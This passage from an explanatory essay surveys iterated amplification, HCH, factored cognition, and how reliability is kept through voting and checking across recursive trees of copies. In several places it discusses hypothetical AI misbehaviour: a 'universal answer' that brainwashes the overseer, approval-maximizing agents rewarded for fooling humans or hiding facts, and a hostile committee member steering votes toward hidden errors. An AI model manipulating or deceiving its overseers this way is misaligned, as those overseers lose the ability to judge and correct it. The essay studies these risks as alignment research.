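One commenter, Richard Kennaway, proposed that Hugh should ask the machine only questions smaller than the one he is answering, by some measure of size that can't keep decreasing forever. For the flour contract, the question whether to sign might have size 2, a question about leaving early size 1, and a question about the wording of one clause size 0. Hugh answers questions of size 0 without help, so those answers depend only on him. They fix his answers to questions of size 1, and together these fix his answers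 to questions of size 2. Every question therefore has exactly one answer, or one set of probabilities over answers if Hugh doesn't always answer the same way.

Another commenter, Vaniver, described what such a process would look like in mathematics. Hugh can't prove a conjecture, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas, so he asks for a proof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma splits it up again. A few levels down, a copy finds that he can prove his piece without splitting it, and the copies pass their proofs back up the tree. Hugh can note on each question how many times he has already divided it, and a copy who is stuck can report that he made no progress. Different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times, which wastes effort but does no harm.

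Kennaway doubted that a tree restricted in this way achieves much, since it seems to give the answer Hugh would have reached alone, only faster. But speed is much of the tree's purpose, because the real Hugh has a few hours for a decision and the tree can contain centuries of his work. The more serious doubt is whether many short pieces of work can replace one long one.

If questions don't have to shrink, more than one set of answers can fit the definition, as with the oracle in Christiano's account of considered judgment. In both cases, one bad solution can be a "universal answer" that makes its reader repeat it in reply to everything. If Hugh always asks the machine at least one question, a machine that always gives this answer fits the definition as well as one that gives sensible answers.

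The commenter cousin_it raised the universal answer as a problem for HCH. Christiano agreed that specifying Hugh doesn't single out one solution unless the questions are well-founded, meaning that they can't lead back to themselves or go on forever. He wrote that if there is a bad solution, someone has to do the work of ruling it out, and that he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

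Kennaway's rule eliminates the machine that always gives the universal answer. A Hugh with a question of size 0 reads no answers, so no answer can brainwash him. The rule would not help if a Hugh near the bottom came across a harmful text during honest work and passed it up the tree. The rule prevents a bad answer from being caused only by itself, but it doesn't guarantee good answers.

Designers can also build the tree from the bottom. The first version of P predicts how Hugh answers alone, the second predicts how he answers with help from the first, and so on. If the predictions are accurate and the questions shrink, the version *n* steps after the first is right about every question up to size *n*. The universal answer could enter this sequence only if Hugh wrote it at some step or a version of P predicted it by mistake.

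### The training loop

Iterated amplification is a practical way to start with a weak agent and improve it in rounds. In each round, the human first answers questions with help from several copies of the current agent, a step called amplification. A single fast agent then learns to give the same answers without help, which is called distillation. The improved agent assists the human in the next round.

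Christiano and colleagues ran both parts continuously. They called the human H and the agent X, and trained a second model, H′, to stand in for the human. X began by answering at random, and four processes then ran in parallel.

1. Draw a question Q. H asks a subquestion and X answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes an answer A. Save all of H's subquestions and answers.
2. Train H′ to predict the subquestions and answers that H would write.
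3. Draw more questions and have H′ answer them in H's place, with copies of X as assistants. Save each question with its answer.
4. Train X on these pairs, so that it learns to answer Q with A directly.

H′ saves the human a great deal of work because it only has to learn how he divides questions and combines answers, which takes far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole problem. But H′ must be trained continually, because X's answers keep changing and H′ has to predict how the human would respond to the new ones.

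At first, X's answers are nonsense, and H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer questions that split into simple pieces, and X learns to answer these without splitting them. At every stage, H with copies of X as assistants is only modestly better than X alone, but this is enough for X to learn from. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of H. It may find these answers by a completely different method, because it doesn't imitate how the team works.

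The questions in step 1 have to include the kinds of subquestion that H asks, as well as the questions people care about, because otherwise X isn't trained to be H's assistant. In the experiments on five kinds of algorithmic puzzle, X learned almost as quickly from this method as it did from correct answers, but a short program replaced the human.

One of these programs, which finds the shortest path between two points in a network, breaks the rule that questions must shrink. To choose the first step from *x* to *y*, it asks X the same question. It then asks again or picks a random neighbour of *x* to get an alternative. If both are possible steps, it returns the one closer to the destination. Repeating the question does no harm here because the program checks X's answer against alternatives, so a better random step will eventually replace a bad one. Hugh has no such test for a universal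 answer that has already persuaded him.

### Imitation or approval

Step 4 trains X to imitate the amplified overseer. An approval-directed agent would instead search the possible answers to a question for the one the amplified overseer rates highest, as William_S (2019) describes in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but suspected that many important applications would need an agent that maximizes a reward learned from the amplified overseer.

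In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compares the two methods by what each would produce with unlimited data, model size and training time. Imitation would produce HCH. Every decision in the tree would be one a human would make, so the system's safety would depend on who these humans were and what instructions they followed. They might still do something harmful, by accident or on purpose, but nothing in the tree would be trying to influence them.

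Maximizing approval produces a different tree, in which humans alternate with models. Each model gives whatever answer will win a human's approval, and models trained in the same way advise that human. Maximizing approval therefore puts optimization pressure on the judge at every level. Hubinger points out that it directly rewards a model for fooling the human and could also make the model more likely to hide facts from them.

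This pressure can be strong. Suppose one possible answer in 500 is wrong but so convincing that Hugh and his assistants would rate it 1, while no correct answer would get more than 0.9. An agent that searches through 1,000 random answers has an 86% chance of finding a convincing wrong one, and will choose it if it does. An agent trained by imitation would give such an answer only as often as Hugh would write one with his assistants' help.

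The case for training on approval rather than imitation is that people can often recognize a good idea they would never have had. An agent that maximizes approval might offer the humans in the tree arguments that no human would have found, while an imitator is limited to what those humans could write. An agent might also learn more efficiently from ratings than from a measure of how closely its answers match a human's. Whether training on approval makes the agent more useful depends on how soon bad ideas are discovered. Hubinger warns that if this takes a long time, the method may look much better at first than it really is.

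Designers could try to combine the two by having Hugh write his own answer first and then rate the agent's answer by how close it is to his. Hubinger notes that this version of approval could lead back to HCH. But Hugh still has to read the agent's answer to rate it, and a persuasive answer might change his mind about what counts as close.

It also matters when Hugh gives his approval. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) discusses an argument by the alignment researcher Abram Demski (IDA is another abbreviation for iterated amplification). If an agent wants a high rating from Hugh after it has acted, it has a reason to brainwash him first. But if Hugh rates plans before the agent carries them out, he will give a plan to brainwash him a low rating. The post compares this to a man who wants the respect of an honest friend he admires. He could win it by a trick, but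 he is put off when he imagines what his friend would think of the trick.

MONA, the training method David Lindner discussed on AXRP, also relies on approval of single actions, to stop agents from learning multi-step tricks that raise their reward. Rating plans in advance protects Hugh from what a plan would do to him later, but not from a plan whose description misleads him as he reads it.

Demski saw two further difficulties. An agent considers far too many plans for a person to rate, so it needs a learned model of Hugh, which may be inaccurate. Hugh may also not understand a technical plan. Amplification is meant to solve the second problem by giving Hugh assistants who can explain the plan. The 2026 post keeps the idea of approval but rejects this solution because its author doubts that any form of iterated amplification would work very well.

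Imitation looks safer than approval when Hugh, with the copies' help, can write a good answer himself, because training then doesn't push the agent to exploit his mistakes. But it is safer only if Hugh doesn't himself search for the answer that most appeals to him. If he chooses a supplier by having copies of the agent write a hundred sales pitches and picking the most persuasive, an agent that imitates him perfectly will do the same.

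## Can many short judgments equal one long one?

The amplified overseer is useful only if it judges better than Hugh does alone, whether the agent imitates it or seeks its approval. Short pieces of work, by copies who each see a small part of the problem, would have to add up to something like long thought. Researchers call this idea factored cognition, or the decomposition hypothesis. The strong form is that a large enough tree of people who each work for a day can answer any question that one person could answer by thinking for a very long time.

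One argument for the hypothesis is that a person who spends a hundred years on a problem also splits it into parts, works on one part at a time, and chooses the next part in light of what he has found. Hugh does the same in the tree, since each question he asks can depend on the answers so far. But a fresh copy of Hugh has only the message someone wrote for him, while the lone thinker wakes up with everything he learned the day before, including hunches he couldn't put into words.

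### A billion days

The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano to consider a tree of definite size. Each person thinks for one day and can put ten questions to the level below, and there are ten levels. What is the hardest problem this tree could solve? The top level has one person, the next has ten, and the last has a billion, so the total is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

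or about 3 million person-years. Nine out of ten of these people are on the bottom level, where they have a day and no assistants.

Christiano guessed that the tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", though he said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. He wanted to allow pointers, which are short labels that let one copy refer another to a large body of work without reading all of it. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like at each level. Christiano did not answer in that thread.

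Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity to the finished theory. The tree has plenty of labour to match that, but Einstein spent part of the time learning the geometry of curved spaces, and nobody in the tree has more than a day to learn anything. A copy who needs that geometry can ask others to do calculations with it, but he still has to understand their answers well enough to know what to ask next.

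### Steps that have to wait for each other

If everyone in this tree sends out all ten questions at once, no chain of work is longer than ten days. Some problems need longer chains. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some enormous fixed number, and repeating this a million times. Each step needs the result of the one before, and there is no known way to skip ahead unless you know the factors of the enormous number. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised this objection to the idea that several copies of a person who each think for three months could replace one who thinks for six. He argued that for many computations, extra workers give no significant speed-up unless their number grows exponentially.

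Christiano and colleagues had already pointed out that the copies don't need to work at the same time, since each can start when the previous one finishes. If Hugh pauses while he waits for each answer, the tree can do its billion days of work in sequence. Wentworth replied that the messages are then the bottleneck, because a worker can pass on only what he has time to write and the next has time to read. Some computations presumably need to pass on more than that at every handover.

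In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied language models that can call themselves. Each call opens a fresh context (the text the model can see at once) containing only a subtask, and only the answer goes back to the caller. They proved that, in principle, any computable problem can be split up this way so that each context holds just the original input and some brief notes. The notes record a step of the computation and a position in memory, so their length grows only with the logarithm of the running time. For example, about 40 binary digits are enough to identify any step in a computation of a trillion steps.

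The drawback is that the number of nested calls can grow exponentially, and the model may repeat the same subtask many times unless something stores the answers. If each call about one step made two calls about the step before, a computation of a hundred steps would need about 10³⁰ calls.

So a decomposition always exists, but it may be useless to Hugh. The hypothesis is interesting only if the pieces mean something to the people who work on them. A worker who reports which symbol is at position 417 after step 90,000 learns nothing about whether a contract is fair. Wentworth made the same point about having each copy act as a single logic gate, which would avoid his objection but give up any assurance that the whole is safe.

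### Algebra by evening

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, gave a test case in 2018. The workers start out knowing only arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by the end of the day, when their work ends. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization.

Hessian-free optimization is a way to train neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. It can take better steps if it accounts for how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. These rates of change are second derivatives, and the table of them, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Hessian-free optimization computes the table's combined effect along one direction at a time, without ever writing out the whole table.

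Yudkowsky chose this example because it has no obvious everyday counterpart. People can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if one existed, people who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent it. He suspected that the workers could succeed only by following the steps of a program they didn't understand, and their good intentions might then have no effect on what the program did.

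Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether thinking can be decomposed, and he hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results. He didn't offer to run this test, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter.

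Translation is difficult to decompose for another reason. A good translator has read thousands of books in both languages and can tell that a phrase is sarcastic or old-fashioned, often without being able to say why. Someone who doesn't know the language can ask what each word means and which grammatical rules apply, but no list of questions will give him that ability. If Hugh is a translator himself, every copy of him has the skill, so it doesn't need to be decomposed. But that only helps with skills Hugh already has, and it helps less in versions of the scheme where each copy sees so little of the text that he becomes an "impoverished overseer".

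### Puzzles with known pieces

The first experiments on iterated amplification avoided these difficulties by using puzzles that their designers knew how to split. In one of the five puzzles Christiano and colleagues used, the agent saw how a shuffle rearranged 64 items and had to say where one item would end up after many repetitions. To find its place after 32 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 16, then where an item starting from there would be after another 16. The second question can't be written until the first has been answered. Questions about 16 shuffles split into questions about 8 in the same way, and so on down to a single shuffle, whose result can be looked up.

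In the other puzzles, the agent had to evaluate a chain of up to 64 definitions, add up a function's values over every input that matched a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, or find the label attached to a group of linked points. Depending on the puzzle, training used 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that stood in for the human, while an agent trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification roughly doubled the computation per question.

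The result supports part of the hypothesis, since learning to split a problem took far fewer resources than learning to solve it. But the programmers had worked out the splits beforehand, and the paper acknowledges that its results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

### People who see one piece

Ought, a non-profit research organization, tested this with human participants between 2018 and 2020. Some of its early trials were relays, in which each player had a few minutes to work on a programming problem, using a shared document of earlier players' notes and adding their own before passing it on. A typical problem for such a relay is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to give exactly five cubes. The relay's designer thought he would probably solve it in five hours.

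According to a participant Wentworth spoke to, players in the relays used up their turns trying to catch up, repeated each other's work and made little lasting progress. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had expected a relay to take more than fifty times as long as one person on the problem about cubes, or over 1,500 ten-minute turns, because explaining partial work to someone else is so slow. He would have been much more hopeful with half-hour turns.

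The relays are weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a chain of strangers with a few minutes each is a poor version of the tree. An organizer of a relay on math problems wrote in *solving math problems by relay* that the groups had not found the problems easy, but that the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have been the cause. He didn't think he could conclude much about the larger question.

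Ought later switched from splitting up the solving of a problem to splitting up the judging of an expert's answer. This is closer to what an approval-directed agent needs, since Hugh has to rate actions that Arthur has already thought of. Ought (2020) used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a true or false claim about it, and he had to be at least 90% sure which it was. He then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. The judges never saw the review. Each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the claim passed only if every step did.

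The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. They compared the full argument with a version that had quotations but no subclaims, and with the claim alone.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

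The figures are biased in the method's favour, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and separately for each row. With three other rules, accuracy for the full argument was 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The last two rows differ by about two claims, which is too few to show that subclaims helped.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A reader of the whole review would know that the critic meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through the text and no short quotation could correct that impression. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A critic might convey over two paragraphs that a film is good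 without any single sentence proving it. Ought expected larger trees to help by leaving room to discuss such nuances. That may be right, but someone still has to notice a nuance before anyone can write a subclaim about it.

### Books and long prompts

Summarizing a book divides more naturally into a tree of short tasks. Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize short passages, then to summarize groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could supervise each step without reading the book. People who had read the books then scored the final summaries out of 7. About 5% of the scores were 6, which is close to the average for a summary written by a person, and about 15% were 5.

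The summaries often read like lists of events. This fits how the system made them, because a model summarizing chapter 3 of a detective novel has no access to chapter 30, where the broken clock turns out to matter. A person who reads the whole book can reconsider what was important. In a tree, a higher level would have to detect that something might be missing and send another query about it.

Wu's system always divided a book in the same way, but newer models choose the divisions themselves. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored a long text outside the model's context and let the model write code to search it, cut it up and call itself on the pieces. The model could then handle inputs more than ten times longer than it could normally read. With GPT-5, the median improvement across four kinds of long-text task was 26% over a method that keeps compressing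 the text and 13% over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at a similar cost. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way, and the trained version beat the original by a median of 28%.

This is good evidence that a model can organize copies of itself to do better than it does alone, at least when the difficulty is too much to read. But by default the copies could not make further calls, so the trees had only one level of helpers. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and tried deeper recursion. With deeper recursion, the models overthought and made redundant calls, which led to badly formatted output, long delays and a surge in generated text.

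Yang and colleagues proved that one level of recursive calls can match any method that keeps all its work in a single context, such as periodic summarizing, and that deeper recursion can do more. They also trained one model to solve logic puzzles by trying a value for a variable and calling itself on what remained, and another to evaluate Go positions on a four-by-four board. The Go model beat models that kept everything in one context and coped better with problems longer than those it had trained on. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also compares recursive models with ordinary ones that reason in a single growing text.

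As in 2018, though, the puzzles had known pieces, and the Go model learned from an exact solver's records. Models can follow a good decomposition to considerable depth when someone has shown them what it looks like, but there is much weaker evidence that they can go beyond one level when they have to find their own.

### The infinite bureaucracy

Wentworth thinks finding good decompositions is the main obstacle for people too. In 2022 he published an attack on the approach, which he called an uncharitable rant and did not fully endorse on reflection. He described HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, as an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders say it would have no office politics because all the copies want to help. Wentworth answered that most real bureaucrats are also decent people who want to help. He thinks large organizations fail because it is hard to divide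 a problem into parts that make sense on their own, and hard for people without the background to tell which answers are good.

Wentworth's main example is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what he wants but doesn't know the law, and his lawyer doesn't know the business. An owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries and have found no general method. The same problem arises when a designer who can't program works with an engineer. Wentworth accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well. But an approach to alignment that depends on decomposition has to split nearly every problem it meets, including judging a new AI system, and a single problem that can't be split well could be enough to make it fail.

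A commenter with experience of engineering teams explained why such problems are hard to divide. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they talk constantly and end up knowing much of each other's work. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with the device's laser is to change its algorithm, and someone asked only about the laser won't think of that. He thought the project would collapse if the ten were replaced with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

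Wei Dai, himself a longtime critic of HCH, doubted the comparison with bureaucracies. Economists explain most of the inefficiency of organizations by the conflicting interests of the people in them, and copies of one person have no such conflicts. He asked why the old problems should remain if the labour is also free. Wentworth replied that start-ups of about twenty people, all working toward the same goal, still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter said that during the pandemic his housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection. Most of the negotiation stopped once they agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of infection he took on. The difficulty had been finding out what each activity was worth to other people, which they couldn't learn through good will alone.

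Shah gave more specific reasons why the tree might do better than an office. Its members are copies of a single model, so designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and every copy will know it, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth agreed, but said that if this was what made the scheme work, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now. Shah also said that a hundred rounds in which each agent asks two subquestions would approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies no human organization has tried. This didn't persuade Wentworth, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

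Others argued that the tree does not need to be efficient. Many teams could each work on the original question, undivided, trying different approaches and criticizing each other, and 99% of the tree's effort could go to catching mistakes. This answers the objection that decomposition is inefficient. Wentworth's deeper worry is that a person who can't tell an expert from a prestigious fake also can't tell who is qualified to advise him on the matter. The argument is less convincing against this worry, because more copies of that person would share his ignorance.

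Iterated amplification requires less than HCH, as another commenter noted, because each round only has to improve on the last. Christiano and colleagues thought it would be enough for ten agents together to do 10% better than one. Recursive language models already meet that standard on long documents. But the gains have to continue from round to round until the overseer can judge whatever the agent proposes. If the problem is like the contract, where the owner and the lawyer each lack what the other knows, the best available way of dividing it may stop helping well before then, and the agent would learn nothing new from further rounds.

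## Do occasional failures multiply from round to round?

Each round of amplification gives Hugh more helpers, and any of them can fail. Christiano modelled an agent as having a small fixed chance of being hostile and otherwise being trustworthy. Suppose that chance is 1%, copies of the agent fail independently, and Hugh consults ten copies before he answers. If one bad copy is enough to spoil his answer, all ten must be good, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. Hugh therefore fails 9.6% of the time.

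The next agent learns from Hugh's answers, so it fails 9.6% of the time too. In the second round Hugh consults ten copies of this agent, and at least one of them fails in 63% of cases. After the third round the failure rate is 99.996%. Starting with a much better agent only delays this. Because each round multiplies a small failure rate by about ten, an agent that fails once in a million times reaches 63% after six rounds instead of two.

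This arithmetic overstates the failure rate if Hugh recognizes and ignores some bad answers. If he catches nine in ten, the rate stays near 1%. The arithmetic understates the rate if distillation adds failures.

### Three agents and a vote

A computer that must not fail can run the same calculation three times and take the majority result. In 2016 Christiano proposed a similar procedure for agents, which he called reliability amplification.

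1. Draw three copies of the agent.
2. Let them discuss the question for a while.
3. Have each copy propose an action.
4. Have each copy vote for every proposal it approves of, and choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If all three copies are good, the winning proposal is good. If two or three are bad, the vote fails. If each copy has a failure rate of *e*, the chance of this is 3*e*² − 2*e*³, which is about 0.03% when *e* is 1%.

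The case of one bad copy and two good ones is far more common, with a probability of nearly 3*e*. If the committee chose a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time and so fail as often as a single agent. In the best case, the two good copies always recognize each other's proposals as good and outvote the bad one, which lowers the failure rate from *e* to about 3*e*².

Suppose each of Hugh's ten assistants is a committee of three. One round changes the failure rate from *e* to about 10 × 3*e*² = 30*e*², which is lower only if *e* is below about 1 in 30. The figures in the table are illustrative calculations for this best case.

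| Failure rate | Single agents, starting at 1% | Committees, starting at 1% | Committees, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 9.6% | 0.30% | 7.0% |
| After two rounds | 63% | 0.027% | 13% |
| After three rounds | 99.996% | 0.0002% | 39% |

Christiano noted that the reliability of the human and of the training limits what voting can achieve. If distillation adds failures in 0.1% of cases each round, the committees that start with a 1% failure rate settle at about 0.1%. If it adds 1%, failures grow from round to round despite the voting, however low the starting rate.

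Good copies may also fail to recognize a bad proposal. Suppose a committee of three with one bad member picks the bad proposal one time in five. Each vote then multiplies a small failure rate by 0.6, which doesn't offset the tenfold increase from consulting ten assistants. Christiano suggested repeating the procedure, so that committees vote on the proposals of other committees. Five levels of voting would offset the increase in this example, but each assistant would then consist of 3⁵ = 243 agents.

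### What a vote costs

Running a calculation three times takes three times the work but doesn't make any single run harder. But the members of a committee have to explain their proposals and criticize each other's, which leaves them less time to think about the question. Voting therefore makes the agent more reliable but less capable, the opposite of amplification's effect.

Christiano stated when the two together come out ahead. Suppose a vote divides the failure rate by *R* and lowers capability by Δ, while a step of amplification multiplies the failure rate by *R*′ and raises capability by Δ′. Both reliability and capability can grow if

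Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability given up to regain that unit. The logarithms are there because failure rates multiply from step to step while gains in capability add.

With ten assistants, *R*′ is 10. In the best case, a vote at a failure rate of 1% has an *R* of about 33, so it can reduce capability by up to one and a half times what a step of amplification adds. If the committee accepts one bad proposal in five, *R* is only 1.67, and the vote can reduce capability by at most 22% of what the step adds.

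Christiano thought combining amplification with voting was almost guaranteed to work if voting reduces the failure rate *e* to something like 3*e*² and *e* starts small enough. Suppose recovering the capability lost in one vote takes two steps of amplification, which together multiply the failure rate by 100. The whole cycle then changes *e* to about 300*e*², which is an improvement whenever *e* is below 1 in 300. He expected real agents to do worse than this best case, and he considered his general condition plausible but far from certain.

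### When good agents disagree

Majority voting works for calculations because all the correct runs give the same number, but many of Hugh's questions have more than one good answer. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. Three agents will usually propose three different answers. If the good agents can't recognize each other's answers as good, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

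Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. In their example, one of several possible actions is secretly bad, and each proposal is equally likely to be any of them. A judge that has no information about which action is bad cannot be sure of doing better than chance, however many proposals it sees.

They also showed that repetition can make a judge reliable even if it is only slightly better than chance. If the judge prefers a good proposal to a bad one 55% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over about 920 comparisons will be right at least 99% of the time.

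In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 nano tried to fix bugs in real software. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0% of them, and a selector that could not see the final tests reached 76.4%. In a separate experiment with another model, giving the judge more of the surrounding code, which more attempts would not have provided, raised its advantage over chance from 4 to 9 percentage points and its share of the possible improvement from 24% to 40%.

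Voting is even harder when a task takes many steps. Suppose three agents play chess as a committee, and each proposes a first move from a different plan. Choosing one of these moves commits the committee to a plan that only one member fully understands. If that member later fails, the other two may not know how to continue. Christiano therefore required the agents to be able to agree on a plan that any of them could carry on.

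He also assumed that the members are about equally capable. With three members, the chance that at least one is bad is nearly 3*e*. If the bad member is much smarter than the others, it may win without getting its own proposal chosen. It can vote for whichever of the other two proposals contains a mistake that the good members have missed and so can't guard against.

### Why ratings tolerate more failures than imitation

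Christiano pointed out that random failures do less harm when an agent learns from ratings than when it imitates answers. If Hugh gives a disastrous answer 1% of the time, a perfect imitator will do the same. But an agent trained on his ratings will choose the action with the highest average rating, and on a scale from 0 to 1, a 1% chance of failure can change that average by at most 0.01.

Suppose Hugh would normally rate a good action 0.9 and a disastrous one 0, but when he fails he rates the good action 0 and the disastrous one 1. If he fails 1% of the time, the good action averages 0.891 and the disastrous one 0.01. If he fails 9.6% of the time, as in the first round with ten assistants, the averages are 0.81 and 0.096. In both cases the agent should choose the good action every time, so it doesn't pass Hugh's failures on to the next round.

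This protection is weaker when the ratings are close. In the bridge example, staying put rated only 0.005 higher than crossing, and a 1% failure rate could reverse their order. The agent may also fail to learn which action has the highest average, and amplification can multiply those mistakes too. Averaging won't help if Hugh gives a particular bad action a high rating every time.

### The price of checking every answer

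In *Odds Law* (2026), Aksu derived how reliability falls in a tree of questions. Suppose each question splits into *b* smaller ones, a question at the bottom gets a right answer with probability *p*, and combining right answers succeeds with probability *c*. If *r*(*d*) is the chance that a tree with *d* levels of splitting gives a right answer, then

*r*(0) = *p* and *r*(*d*) = *c* × *r*(*d* − 1)ᵇ.

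With *b* = 10, *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 1, this gives the same failure rates as Hugh's ten unchecked assistants. In Aksu's example, *b* = 3, *p* = 0.55 and *c* = 0.9, and the chance of a right answer is 15% with one level of splitting, 0.3% with two and less than one in ten million with three.

To keep failures from multiplying, each answer needs checking before anyone uses it. Suppose a check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Passing it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 80/20, or 4. A tree with three branches per question and four levels of splitting has 121 answers to check. To keep the overall failure rate below 1%, each can be wrong at most 0.0083% of the time. Aksu calculates that this takes seven independent checks per answer if answers start out right 55% of the time.

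Many right answers will also fail at least one of the seven checks, and the system must then try again. A formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the amount of computation required. With these acceptance rates, only 21% of right answers pass all seven checks, and each question needs about 8.7 attempts on average. If each attempt uses one call to the model for the answer and seven for the checks, the tree needs about 8,400 calls, compared with 121 when nothing is checked. In larger trees, the number of checks per answer grows only logarithmically with the number of answers, but retries add more calls.

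Aksu concludes that deep trees can stay reliable if and only if the checks are informative. The "only if" is too strong, because Aksu's results show that voting can also correct an answer when there is one right answer and each attempt finds it more than half the time. Checking usually needs far fewer calls, though. Aksu estimates that raising accuracy from 55% to 99.9% takes about 1,400 votes but only five checks, or a few dozen calls including retries.

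Both methods depend on independence, since a second check adds little if it repeats the mistakes of the first. Adding up the remaining failures does not require independence. Sunkaraneni and colleagues showed that the chance of failing somewhere in a sequence is at most the number of steps times the highest chance of failure at any step, even if one step affects the next. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026), another preprint on recursive calls, also derives a bound on how accuracy falls with depth, assuming that the model handles short inputs accurately and that combining the results is reliable.

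Zhao and colleagues tested their formulas on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with sequences of 16 arithmetic steps in which each result was the input to the next. The model made errors in 4.9% of the steps. If errors were independent, this rate would leave 45% of the sequences correct, and the model got 51 out of 100 right. When a program checked the result after every four steps and had the model redo any faulty stretch, 99 out of 100 succeeded. This took the equivalent of about 25 calls per sequence instead of 16. Some steps failed far more often than others, so a single failure rate does not describe the model well.

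### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly with gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model. That is about as many chances to fail as in six rounds with ten assistants each.

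Each call to the model handled a single move. The system kept asking for the same move until one answer had three more votes than any other. It also threw away replies that were too long or broke the required format, because the researchers had found that these often came from confused reasoning.

If each reply is right with probability *p* and all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

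1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³).

When *p* is 99.9%, an agent has almost no chance of getting a million moves right in a row without voting, but about a 99.9% chance with it. When *p* is 99%, a lead of three votes gives only a 34% chance of completing the puzzle, but a lead of four raises it to 99%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the method remains practical for very long tasks.

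The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt contained a strategy that determined one correct move at each step, and the model needed only the positions of the disks and the previous move to apply it. Its answers were short enough to compare by exact match. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate on sample moves and calculate how large a lead to require.

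Even so, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish finding a strategy from carrying one out, and their main experiment tested only carrying one out. They report promising early results from a version that also votes on how to split up multiplication problems.

Small steps were also essential. If an agent makes several moves before each vote, the compute needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of moves, because two long answers rarely agree in every detail. Iterated amplification has this problem because distillation trains an agent to answer a whole question at once. A committee of such agents would have to compare long answers, unless it split the question up again for each vote.

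### What approval lacks

Most of these results rely on answers being plainly right or wrong. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) develop a theory of agents that check each other's claims. They make an even stronger assumption, that agents and checks may fail to respond but never certify a wrong claim. This fits a program that verifies formal proofs but not a person who confidently approves a bad contract, and they explicitly leave confident errors out of their theory.

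The method in Watts and Sokol (2026), *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, is closer to approval. A model writes an answer and several checkers vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the model writes a new one. The method doesn't require good answers to match each other, or even to be more common than bad ones.

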